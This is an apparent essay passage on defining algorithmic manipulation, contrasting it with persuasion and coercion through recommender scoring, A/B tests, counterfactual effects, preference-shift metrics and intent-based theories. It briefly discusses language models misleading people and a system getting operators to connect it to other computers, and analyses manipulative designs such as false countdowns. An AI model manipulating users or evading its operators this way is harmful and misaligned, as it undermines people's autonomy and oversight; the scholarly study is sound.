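# Defining algorithmic manipulation: successful behaviour change, intent, and the line with persuasion and coercion

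## Influence, persuasion, coercion and software that changes behaviour

Manipulation is a way of changing what people think or do that most writers distinguish from both honest argument and threats. Algorithmic manipulation is manipulation by software, such as a social media feed, a subscription page, a health app or a chatbot. Such software often influences millions of people without anyone choosing the particular message each of them sees. There is no agreed definition of manipulation. Some theorists look at what the influence changes in the person, others at what the influencer was trying to do, and others at how the influence works. The philosopher Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, observes that designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for quite different faults from designers who think of it as social pressure, and will probably build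 different products.

### Influence and its usual kinds

Influence is the general category, covering anything one party does that affects another's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Much of it is harmless and some of it is unintended. In one of Klenk's examples, a very tall person may intimidate others without meaning to. A passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident immediately changes the driver's behaviour but does nothing wrong. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from a closely related idea in political science, Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all fit this definition.

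Writers on influence usually distinguish rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. One couple's decision can illustrate all three. The bioethicists Osamor and Grady (2018), in *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, describe a woman who has had a mastectomy and whose partner wants her to have breast reconstruction. She agrees to the surgery in every version of the story.

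Rational persuasion is influence by evidence and reasons that the person can weigh and reject. The partner knows how much her appearance means to her, and argues that she will feel more at ease with her body afterwards. She thinks about it and agrees, but she could have said no if she had found the argument weak. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, describes a real case from a Norwegian hospital, where a patient with colorectal cancer was refusing one of two drugs because she feared that numbness would incapacitate her. The doctor explained how a gradual start could prevent severe numbness and why the other drug was riskier for her, and she changed her mind.

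Coercion is influence that leaves a person only one acceptable option, typically by a threat. Here the partner tells the woman that he will leave her if she refuses the operation. She may understand the surgery perfectly well and fully intend to have it. Osamor and Grady still count her choice as non-autonomous, because the threat has displaced the course she would have set for herself. (Philosophers dispute which threats are strong enough, and whether an offer can ever coerce.)

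Manipulation, the disputed term, usually refers to influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and is open to moral objection. For example, the partner might hint that he will find her less attractive without the reconstruction, or limit what he is willing to help pay for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists other tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggerating the advantages of one option, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on someone else's. Some people would not call all of these manipulation. Manipulation also does not always take the decision away from the person. Osamor and Grady think the woman's choice may still be autonomous enough if she understands her options and knows she can go against her partner's wishes.

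Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means deliberately steering people towards better choices in subtle, non-coercive ways, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Philosophers have not settled when nudging counts as manipulation.

### The continuum model

The threefold division owes much to medical ethics, where a patient's consent is supposed to be free of manipulation. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, set it out in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They placed the three kinds on a line that, as Fleisje describes it, runs from controlling to non-controlling influence, with coercion at the controlling end, manipulation in the middle and persuasion at the other end.

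Their example is a patient who needs a drug. A physician could convince the patient with reasons or coerce the patient into taking it, but there are also cases in between. Suppose the physician makes it clear that a refusal will be upsetting. The patient is intimidated and takes the drug to stay on good terms, while remaining unconvinced that it is the best course. Refusing would have been awkward, but far from impossible. Where a case falls between persuasion and coercion depends on the amount of pressure, or how hard the influence is to resist.

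Faden and Beauchamp, quoted by Osamor and Grady, define the middle region as a "catch-all category for any intentional and successful influence" that either alters the choices a person actually has, without coercion, or alters how the person perceives those choices, without persuasion. The influencer must intend the influence, and an attempt must succeed to count, but both requirements are controversial.

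A story that Noggle takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow illustrates the two ways of working. Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He climbs it, and the police talk him down and bring him back with a recommendation that the clinic keep him for observation. Smith has changed the state of mind of the police, who now believe he is a suicide risk. The officer, who heard the plan in advance, need not believe anything new, but Smith has changed the officer's situation so that refusing is no longer a workable choice. Software can also work in both ways, because an interface can change what users believe about their options as well as the options themselves.

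Treating manipulation as a catch-all category makes it include acts that few people would call manipulation. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) objects that it would include a professor offering students extra credit for attending a lecture, and a husband saying flattering things to cheer up his wife after a hard day.

Robert Noggle's 1996 counterexample is a candidate who dresses well for a job interview, hoping to make a good impression. One smart outfit gives the interviewer very little evidence of what the candidate is like the rest of the year, so this is hardly rational persuasion. It is not coercion either, because nobody has been threatened. The continuum model would therefore class it as manipulation, the category between the two, but it seems odd to say that the candidate is manipulating the interviewer, at least if the word implies blame. Klenk uses the example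 directly against the continuum model and concludes that such a broad criterion would burden software design with requirements aimed at influence that nobody has reason to mind.

Someone who favours the continuum can accept the odd result by treating manipulation as a neutral word for everything in the middle, with dressing up as an innocent case. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes some way in this direction. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, treats rational persuasion, deception and coercion as the neighbouring concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his account also covers kind acts such as calming a person's insecurities to make a conversation easier. This use of the word is coherent, but it doesn't separate the things in the middle that people object to from the things they don't. Blumenthal-Barby would rather drop the term and speak of "nonargumentative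 influence", which has two types. One bypasses a person's reasoning, as defaults and framing do. The other runs counter to it, as social pressure does, and people are often quite aware of it while it happens.

Papers also define persuasion and coercion differently, so a reader who doesn't check each paper's definitions is likely to misread them. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) points out that psychologists treat "persuasion" as a synonym for influence, while philosophers stress its rational side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the broad sense and treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents influencing each other, also treats manipulation as a technique of persuasion, but it defines coercion as "the manipulation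 of a target's incentives" by threats and costs.

The term "rational persuasion" helps, but some cases are still hard to classify. In one of Fleisje's hospital recordings, a man facing a kidney stone operation dreaded the needle for a spinal block and wanted general anaesthesia. The doctor kept giving reasons for the spinal block, and the man finally consented, hesitantly, though he apparently still preferred general anaesthesia. It is doubtful that the doctor's arguments were what led him to agree.

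The continuum therefore fails as a definition of manipulation, because being neither rational persuasion nor coercion may be necessary for manipulation but is not sufficient. It is still useful as a rough guide to where to look for manipulation.

### Software tuned to a measured result

The behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg uses the term "persuasive technology" for interactive software designed to change attitudes or behaviour. Debates about manipulation cover software such as recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products each user sees, and subscription interfaces, which govern how people join, renew and leave. They also cover health apps, which try to get users to exercise, eat differently or take medicine on time. Klenk imagines an AI health assistant that uses a person's recent purchases to produce the message "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal".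 Chatbots, another example, can influence people over a whole conversation.

Developers usually tune such software to improve a metric, such as watch time for a video service, clicks or sales for a shop, or renewals for a subscription business. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) cites YouTube's recommender system as an example of software optimised for user engagement.

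The social network X offers a fairly detailed view of the procedure, because it released the code of its recommendation algorithm in January 2026, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. For each post that might go into a user's feed, the system takes the user's past engagement and predicts the probability of 15 different actions. PPC Land's list includes liking the post, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and lingering on it (dwell time), along with unfavourable reactions such as muting, blocking or reporting the author. The system then combines the predictions into one weighted score. In its simplest form the sum is

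score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight that the company has given to that action, negative for something like a block. Posts with higher scores get better places in the feed.

Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of getting its author blocked, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a block, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks above post A. The reply term is the same whether people reply because the post taught them something or because it made them furious.

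A company can test a subscription page with a simpler method, the A/B test. The company shows the existing page to one random group of users and a new page to another, counts the renewals in each group and keeps whichever page did better. Because the groups are random, the gap in renewals is an estimate of the new page's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it. A company can run hundreds of these tests without anyone forming a theory of why some pages do better.

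### Five designs with the same result

This invented example holds the measured result fixed and varies everything else. A company sells online photo storage. Subscriptions renew automatically each year unless the user cancels, and 20% of users currently renew. The company tests five new designs, each on its own random group of 1,000 users. In every group 300 people renew, where about 200 would have done so under the old design, so the counterfactual effect of each design is about ten percentage points.

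- (a) Accurate information about the service. The app shows users a correct account of the price, the storage limit and the features, including some that many of them had never noticed.
- (b) A reminder the user asked for. When they signed up, these users requested a weekly reminder to back up their new photos. The app starts sending it, they use the service more, and more of them keep it.
- (c) A false countdown. A clock on the renewal page counts down the last ten minutes in which users can supposedly keep their current price. The price will be the same tomorrow, and the clock restarts on every visit.
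- (d) A cancellation process made long and tiring. Users who want to leave have to click through page after page of questions and then telephone during office hours. Some of them give up partway.
- (e) A threat to delete the user's stored photos. Anyone who begins to cancel sees a message that the company will delete all their photos the same day, which leaves no time to download them.

The five designs look the same in the company's records, with 300 renewals each. Most people would still describe them differently, but it is hard to say what the difference is. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use the term "demarcation problem" for the task of giving an account of manipulation that separates it from neighbouring forms of influence such as persuasion and coercion. They group the existing answers by whether they appeal to the outcome of an influence, the process by which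 it works, or a norm that it violates. They treat intention separately because any intention that manipulation requires is presumably required for coercion too. Other theorists give intention a much larger role. For the photo company, the question is whether some of these five designs are manipulation because of their result, the intent behind them or the method they use.

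## The case for defining manipulation by its effect

An effect-based definition has the practical advantage of starting from something a company can count. The photo company knows exactly how many people renewed under each of its five designs, but it may know much less about why they renewed or what its designers intended. The philosopher Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for a definition of this kind for language models.

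Part of his argument is that it can be hard to find an intention to deceive behind a language model's output. On the traditional view, deceiving people requires intending to make them believe something one thinks is false. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and even if they do, it would be hard to work out which ones. The people using the model may not intend to deceive anyone. A political campaign might use a model to write an individual text message to each voter, and some of the messages might mislead without anyone on the staff knowing. Someone who looks for an intention may then find no manipulator, even though the messages misled voters.

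Tarsney also thinks effects are the practical concern. A system that can get consumers to buy a harmful product, or get its own operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

Anyone running an A/B test can also measure a system's effects without examining its code. Researchers outside the company need its permission to run one, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that platforms rarely give it. Developers who measure only engagement, however, can miss large effects on people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on the usual metrics, provided the user stayed engaged.

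### Three claims about success

The slogan "manipulation is successful behaviour change" can make three different claims.

Defining manipulation by its effect can mean that nothing counts as manipulation unless it changes somebody's behaviour. Faden and Beauchamp's catch-all category has this requirement, and some ordinary verbs work the same way. For example, a lawyer who fails to win over a jury hasn't convinced it. On this reading, a false countdown that every user ignores is at most an attempt at manipulation.

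It can also mean that success is sufficient, so that any influence that changes behaviour as planned is manipulation. This much stronger claim covers all five of the photo company's designs, including the accurate information. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a similar, cautious proposal to class all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative. They object that a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it changes what students believe, and that people can knowingly ask for such influence.

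The claim can also mean that the size of the change measures the degree of manipulation. The five designs would then be equally manipulative, because each changed behaviour by ten percentage points, and a design that changed it by twenty would be twice as manipulative. Someone can accept this without accepting that success is sufficient for manipulation, just as the sum stolen is a reasonable measure of how serious a theft is but does not determine whether a payment was a theft.

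An A/B test is most directly relevant to the claim that success is necessary, because it can show whether behaviour changed. The other two claims require an argument about which changes count as manipulation.

### The counterfactual effect

Let Y be 1 for a user who renews and 0 for one who does not, and let E stand for the average over all users. The counterfactual effect of a design can then be written as

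effect = E[Y with the design] − E[Y without it]

which for the photo company is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

Comparing people's behaviour before and after they meet a design misses the design's influence when it keeps someone where they are. All 1,000 users in each group were subscribers before the renewal date, and 300 were subscribers after it. A before-and-after comparison therefore shows a fall of 70 percentage points, even for the tiring cancellation process (d), which kept about 100 people subscribed. One of those people set out to cancel and gave up on the fourth page of questions. She subscribed last year and she subscribes this year, so the before-and-after change is 1 − 1 = 0. Without the obstruction she would have left, so the effect on her is 1 − 0 = 1.

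The same figures give an estimate of how many renewals the design is responsible for. If it put nobody off, the 300 renewals consist of 200 that would have happened anyway and 100 that the design produced, and its share is

(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. They show that the simple calculation is right only under two conditions. First, the groups must not differ systematically in anything else that affects renewals, which random assignment ensures. Second, the design must never cause anyone to cancel who would otherwise have renewed, a condition known as monotonicity.

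Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) stress in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* that monotonicity can fail even in a randomised experiment. The false countdown (c) could easily annoy people. Suppose it drove away 50 of the 200 users who would have renewed without it. Then only 150 of the 300 renewals would have happened anyway, and the clock caused the other half. If it drove away all 200, it caused all 300 renewals. In each case the company would see the same renewal rates, 20% without the clock and 30% with it, so the share of renewals caused by the clock could be anything from one third to all of them.

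Nobody can tell from the data which users renewed only because of the countdown, since no user goes through the same renewal both with and without it. A user who complains that the countdown made her renew may well be right, but the company's figures alone show only that the probability is at least one in three. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled a risk, because the exposure is then more likely than not to have caused a given case. By that rule, the countdown would have to raise the renewal rate above 40%.

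An average effect can also hide effects on particular people. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example whose numbers could apply to a subscription page. Half the users are new customers, and a design raises their renewal rate from 10% to 40%. The other half are old customers, and it lowers theirs from 80% to 10%. Overall renewals fall from 45% to 25%, so the company would presumably drop the design. Yet of every 200 users, 50 renew under it, and at least 30 of them would not have renewed without it. Anyone who defines manipulation by its effect therefore has to decide whether they mean the average effect or the effect on particular people.

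### Departure from initial preferences

A count of renewals also doesn't show whether the change was bad. Researchers who study recommender systems have tried to account for this by comparing what users do with what they prefer, and the easiest preferences to use are the ones users had at the start. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2022) equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference".

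Zhu and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean a recommender's exploiting people's psychological weaknesses, intentionally or not, to do better on metrics such as clicks. They add that it happens when users' behaviour contradicts their initial preferences. However, they measure only the results, not whether the system exploited a weakness to get them.

In one of their simulations, users choose between three ways to travel. The favourite is fast and expensive, the second is slow and cheap, and the third is slightly slower and more expensive than the second. Hardly anyone wants the third option, but it makes the second look good by comparison (the decoy effect). With the favourite at the top of the list, the average chance of a click on each option was 25.6%, and half of all clicks went to the favourite. With the slow option and its decoy at the top, the average chance rose to 26.4%, and the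 favourite's share of clicks dropped to 24%.

To put a number on this, the researchers compare the list that users see (L) with an unbiased list (U), which follows users' initial preferences. C is the click rate and F is the share of clicks that go to initial favourites:

score = exp( max[(F_U − F_L)/(F_U + F_L), 0] + max[(C_L − C_U)/(C_L + C_U), 0] )

The score runs from 1 to about 7.4. The decoy list scores about 1.44 if U is the list with the favourite at the top. In a second experiment, with simulated users modelled on real search data, ranking by initial preferences gave a click rate of 19.6%, with 84% of clicks on favourites. Choosing the order that got the most clicks raised the rate to 23.2% and cut the favourites' share to 55%.

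This corrects a weakness in engagement metrics, since more clicks can mean either that a system is better at identifying what its users like or that it has learned to lead them towards things they didn't favour. But the formula does not quite match the researchers' stated interest in "effective manipulations", meaning those that also bring the platform more clicks. Because it adds the two parts together, a list can score above 1 by getting more clicks even if a larger share of them goes to users' favourites, and users would seem to have little reason to object to that.

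This version makes the value judgement that people's first preferences are the right ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reply that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. A result in *Understanding or Manipulation* supports them. Zhu and colleagues used a simulator built from a games company's logs to measure how far users' favourites had moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different list. A system trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77, but the supposedly unbiased strategy of always following initial preferences still produced 0.65. The researchers subtract the unbiased strategy's figure when they plot these shifts, so in practice they have already begun to measure against what would have happened otherwise.

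### Departure from what would have happened anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call users' initial preferences a "very crude" baseline and propose comparing how users change with how they would have changed if the recommender had not been steering them.

Their method begins with records of what past users saw and what they picked. From these they train a model that estimates each user's current preferences and predicts how those preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since the records contain only the choices. The designers then name some "safe shifts", changes they are prepared to trust, and measure how far the predicted changes depart from them:

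distance = sum over time of E[value of the chosen item under actual preferences − its value under safe-shift preferences]

Suppose a feed gradually moves someone from cookery videos to gambling streams. The streams have a high value by her current tastes and a low value by the tastes she would otherwise have had, so the distance is large.

Ideally, the researchers would base the "natural" shift on how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so the researchers use a recommender that shows random items instead.

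They tested the idea on simulated users. These users behaved more predictably in two regions of the space of possible preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer them there. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a system that maximised only the immediate reward. But the items users chose under the long-term system were worth −0.08 by their original preferences and −1.09 by their natural-shift preferences. When the researchers added both baselines to the training objective, engagement fell to 5.28, and the other two figures rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Some rise in those two figures was expected because the new objective rewarded it. The more useful finding is that engagement was about 30% lower than under the long-term system. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to shift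 preferences, so the experiment does not show how often real recommenders do this.

With this baseline, a user who would have changed anyway no longer looks manipulated, and a user whose tastes the system has frozen can count as affected. But choosing the baseline is now a value judgement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what the absence of a recommender means. It might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and the answers could differ a good deal. People left to themselves might also drift towards more polarised politics, and the method would treat that drift as safe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues do offer safe shifts as a cautious way to flag systems for investigation, and they accept that it will penalise some harmless ones.

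A more basic objection is that people sometimes want to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a co-author who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A feed of recipes that brought this about would cause a shift that random videos probably would not, but the co-author would welcome it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", and that designers also need to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. They admit that this may not solve the problem, because a recommender could influence the meta-preferences too.

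### Departure from what the person would endorse

Tarsney's definition uses the person's own judgement under "semi-ideal conditions" as the baseline. A person is in these conditions if she has been shown all the available information relevant to her choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given the difficulty of the choice. Information is "available" if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions".

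Suppose she is choosing between separate options and would pick option O if the system said nothing. The system's statement is manipulative if it tends to make her pick another option, O′, that she would regard from the semi-ideal position as worse than O in her actual circumstances. The comparison has to use her actual circumstances because her informed self is in a different situation. For example, she may have a very good reason to read all the reviews before buying, even though her informed self has already read them and has no reason to.

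Tarsney deliberately keeps the conditions less than ideal. He does not assume that the person reasons well, draws the right conclusions or has unlimited time, because he wants conditions that researchers could put people in. Using an objective standard, such as what is true or what is good for the person, would require settling controversial questions about rationality and value. By that standard, a system might even be preferable if it hid evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

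The photo company could run a small version of his test on the false countdown. It already knows that 20% renew on the old page and 30% with the clock. It would give a third random group full information about the service and its competitors, allow them a week, and ask which choice they endorse for themselves. If 22% of this group endorse renewing, the clock has moved renewals from slightly too few to far too many. If 35% endorse it, the clock has brought the group closer to its considered view. (These last two figures are invented, and a group average could again hide individuals whom the clock led astray.)

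In the 35% case, Tarsney's definition implies that the countdown is not manipulative on average, although the clock is still false. He could still call it deceptive, because he defines deception separately, by its effect on beliefs, and the clock gives users a false belief about tomorrow's price. He also accepts the general consequence that a system may bypass people's deliberation if it leads them to choices they would endorse on informed reflection. Readers who think the false clock wrongs even the users who end up better off will want a definition that includes the method.

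Unlike the preference-shift measures, this definition allows for welcome changes and does not require imagining a world without recommenders. It still requires a judgement that informed reflection should take precedence over a person's first reaction, and someone has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough. An advantage is that these are closer to ordinary questions of research design than to verdicts on how people should live. In practice, the definition is limited because it covers only statements. It would have to be extended to cover a tiring cancellation process, which may not tell the user anything false or even persuasive. Testing a single language model properly would also take thousands of hours of human work, so Tarsney proposes training other AI systems to do most of the checking.

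### How large a change must be

All these versions leave open how big the departure has to be. An experiment at Facebook makes the question difficult, because its effects were tiny but the public reaction was large. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, studied 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Facebook's news feed omitted a portion of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a portion of those containing negative words for others. For control groups, it omitted a similar proportion of posts at random.

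When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people.

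Statistical significance is a poor threshold for manipulation because it depends partly on how many users a company has. With about 155,000 people in each group, the Facebook researchers could pick up changes too small to detect in the photo company's groups of 1,000. A minimum effect per person would avoid this problem, but by that standard Facebook probably would not count as having manipulated anyone.

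Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, and that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This is a good reason to care about the total harm a platform might do, but a weaker reason to call its influence manipulation. Totals grow with the size of the audience, so an honest newspaper with millions of readers changes more behaviour than a con artist with three victims.

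People may have been upset by something other than the size of the effect. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, attributes the alarm to the implication that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings if it wanted to. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, raised a different concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Both concerns would have some force even if the week's measured effect had been zero. The size of a change is therefore better evidence of how much an influence matters than of whether it is manipulation.

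### Success and goals

The Facebook experiment can also count as a success or a failure depending on what we take its goal to be, even though its effect on users is the same in each case. The paper describes it as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. If the goal was to get people to post more, hiding positive posts failed, because users who saw fewer of them wrote about 3% fewer words. If the goal was to make users sound gloomier, it succeeded very slightly. If the goal was only to learn something, the experiment succeeded whatever happened to users' moods.

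The formula for the counterfactual effect does not include a goal. Y can be renewals, but it can also be hours of sleep or how often people phone their mothers, and a subscription page might conceivably affect all three. The extra renewals count as success because the company wanted renewals. Likewise, the manipulations that Zhu and colleagues call effective are effective at raising the platform's clicks.

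Tarsney's definition doesn't need a goal because it requires only a harmful tendency, whether or not the result serves anyone. The drawback is that a chatbot's honest but confusing answer can be manipulative if it tends to lead people into choices they would not endorse. Putting the word "successful" back would narrow the definition, but a change is successful only relative to an aim, whether that is something a person wanted or a score that developers trained a system to raise.

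## The case for defining manipulation by intent

Many philosophers include the influencer's aim in their definition of manipulation. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) writes that if there is a dominant view of manipulation between people, it is that the influencer must intentionally bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Gorin disputes that manipulation must bypass or subvert these capacities, but his own account still requires it to be deliberate.

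The main reason for defining manipulation by intent is that the same words can be a sincere appeal or a guilt trip. In an example from *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023), a mother reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her and asks, "how can you do this to me?" The daughter has made a minor decision about her own life, which is none of her mother's business. She sees through the guilt trip, and it works on her anyway. If the mother instead sincerely believes that her daughter is treating her badly and ought to feel some guilt, she is making a complaint, even if she is quite wrong, and people can complain about how others treat them without manipulating anyone. Her words and the daughter's guilt and eventual decision could be the same in both versions.

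Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, concludes that manipulation can't be defined by a list of inherently manipulative techniques, because the same technique can be benign or manipulative depending on which way the influencer means to move the other person. He gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, which he calls moral persuasion. A dishonest fundraiser could use the same description to keep donors from asking how much of their money goes on salaries.

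### Leading people astray

Noggle describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts a person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has norms, or conditions it should ideally meet.

Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand. A lie gives someone a false belief, but a red herring can distract them with a true one. In one of Noggle's examples, two people are competing for the affection of a third, who hates shop talk at dinner. One of them mentions a new scientific finding, knowing that her rival will think about it for the rest of the meal. She does this to distract him, though he may be grateful for the information.

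People's desires should match what they think they have most reason to do. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, Satan is trying to get him to act on his hunger against his better judgement. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia.

Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible layoffs at Jill's company so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has no bearing on whose family they should visit.

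On this account, people act manipulatively when they try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of these ideals than they already do. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes the baseline as how closely the person's attitudes would otherwise conform to the norms. An A/B test estimates a similar counterfactual, but here the comparison is part of what the influencer intends, so an attempt can be manipulative even if nothing changes.

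People often disagree about which facts are relevant or how much anger an insult deserves, and Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard. He therefore uses the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation similar to lying, since someone who asserts what he thinks is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Suppose a manager at the photo company orders the countdown (c) believing that the price will stay the same tomorrow, but the finance department is secretly planning to raise it. The countdown is accurate, but the manager was still trying to mislead people. Noggle also thinks that influencers know their own intentions best, and that it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it.

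On this view, sincere people do not manipulate. Noggle accepts this for a racist who shares the fears he stirs up, a child who sulks because he thinks his wishes should come first, and an advertiser who believes in his own emotional pitch, which Gillian Brock had suggested to him as a counterexample. He replies that we can still criticise such people on other grounds, and that a sincere racist may be worse than one who is pretending.

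This reply is convincing about racists, but less so about a company whose staff have convinced themselves that customers who cancel should feel ashamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. Under that standard, the company's shaming messages could be manipulative whatever its staff believed, but someone would have to decide how much shame is appropriate for cancelling photo storage.

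### From trickery to mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "trickery accounts" for views like Noggle's 1996 theory, because the manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind. These accounts do not easily explain why nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are manipulative, since they may not involve a trick. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parents need not believe anything false.

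Noggle later restated his theory to cover pressure as well. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and his 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, defends this "Mistake Account". Trickery makes people adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while manipulative pressure makes them choose against their own better judgment (akrasia). The parents still think the phone is a bad idea, but they buy it to get some peace. A subscriber who gives up on the fourth page of the tiring cancellation process (d) may also still believe that she ought to cancel.

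The encyclopedia summarises the 2025 version as the view that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This wording alone describes how the influence works, and it might include mistakes induced by accident. The word "attempt" in the 2020 version makes that definition clearly intent-based.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, which is acting against your better judgement. An example he borrowed in 2023 from the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests why. You don't want to go on a family camping trip, and your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go. They cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen counts this as manipulation, but you have not acted against your better judgement. Noggle could perhaps reply that your partner has changed your circumstances rather than your mind. In 1996 he hesitated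 to call that manipulation and preferred "maneuvering". But this reply might also mean that the tiring cancellation process isn't manipulation, if giving up really is more sensible than spending an hour on the phone to save a small fee.

De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced that the journal has arranged a debate on these questions. Noggle and Cohen are due to reply to each other in the September 2026 issue, and four more authors are due to comment in the March 2027 issue.

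### Four things that "intent" can mean

When people say that a company intended to manipulate its users, they may be describing any of several states of mind.

They may mean only that the company wanted to change what users did. The photo company wanted more renewals from all five of its designs, including the accurate information (a) and the reminder users had asked for (b). A doctor who explains a treatment also wants to change what the patient does, and so does a robber with a knife. Because honest persuaders and coercers share this aim with manipulators, it shows only that the influence was deliberate. An intent-based definition must therefore specify more than a wish to change behaviour.

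They may mean that the company intended to use bad means. For Noggle, this is an intention to get the result through a false belief, misplaced guilt or some other mistake. Similarly, the psychiatrists Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that influence becomes manipulative when the main intention is no longer to convince people in good faith but to engineer their agreement through pressure. This meaning can distinguish the false countdown from the accurate information, even though the company wanted the same 300 renewals from both.

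They may also mean that the company intended to harm its users, but manipulation doesn't seem to require this. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He means well and she benefits, but it would presumably have been better to help her another way. The photo company's staff might likewise believe that people who leave will lose irreplaceable family pictures. If they use a false countdown to keep them from leaving, they are still trying to mislead them.

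Finally, they may mean that somebody at the company thought of the plan as manipulation. Requiring this would excuse almost everyone, since the staff would more likely say they were creating urgency. Noggle's theory does not require the influencer to have the concept in mind. The manager need only know the deadline is false and want users to believe it, just as people can lie without calling it lying.

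### Recklessness and unrecognised motives

Even requiring an intention to use bad means may be too strict. Suppose a manager's only instruction to the team is to raise renewals to 30%. Someone copies a countdown timer from another website, the test goes well, and the manager approves it without asking whether the price will really change. The manager would have been just as happy with a real deadline, so there was no plan to mislead anyone.

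The philosopher Marcia Baron's weaker requirement covers this case. She argues, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator may have only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning an intent to get other people to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. The manager intends the renewals and doesn't care whether they come from a false belief.

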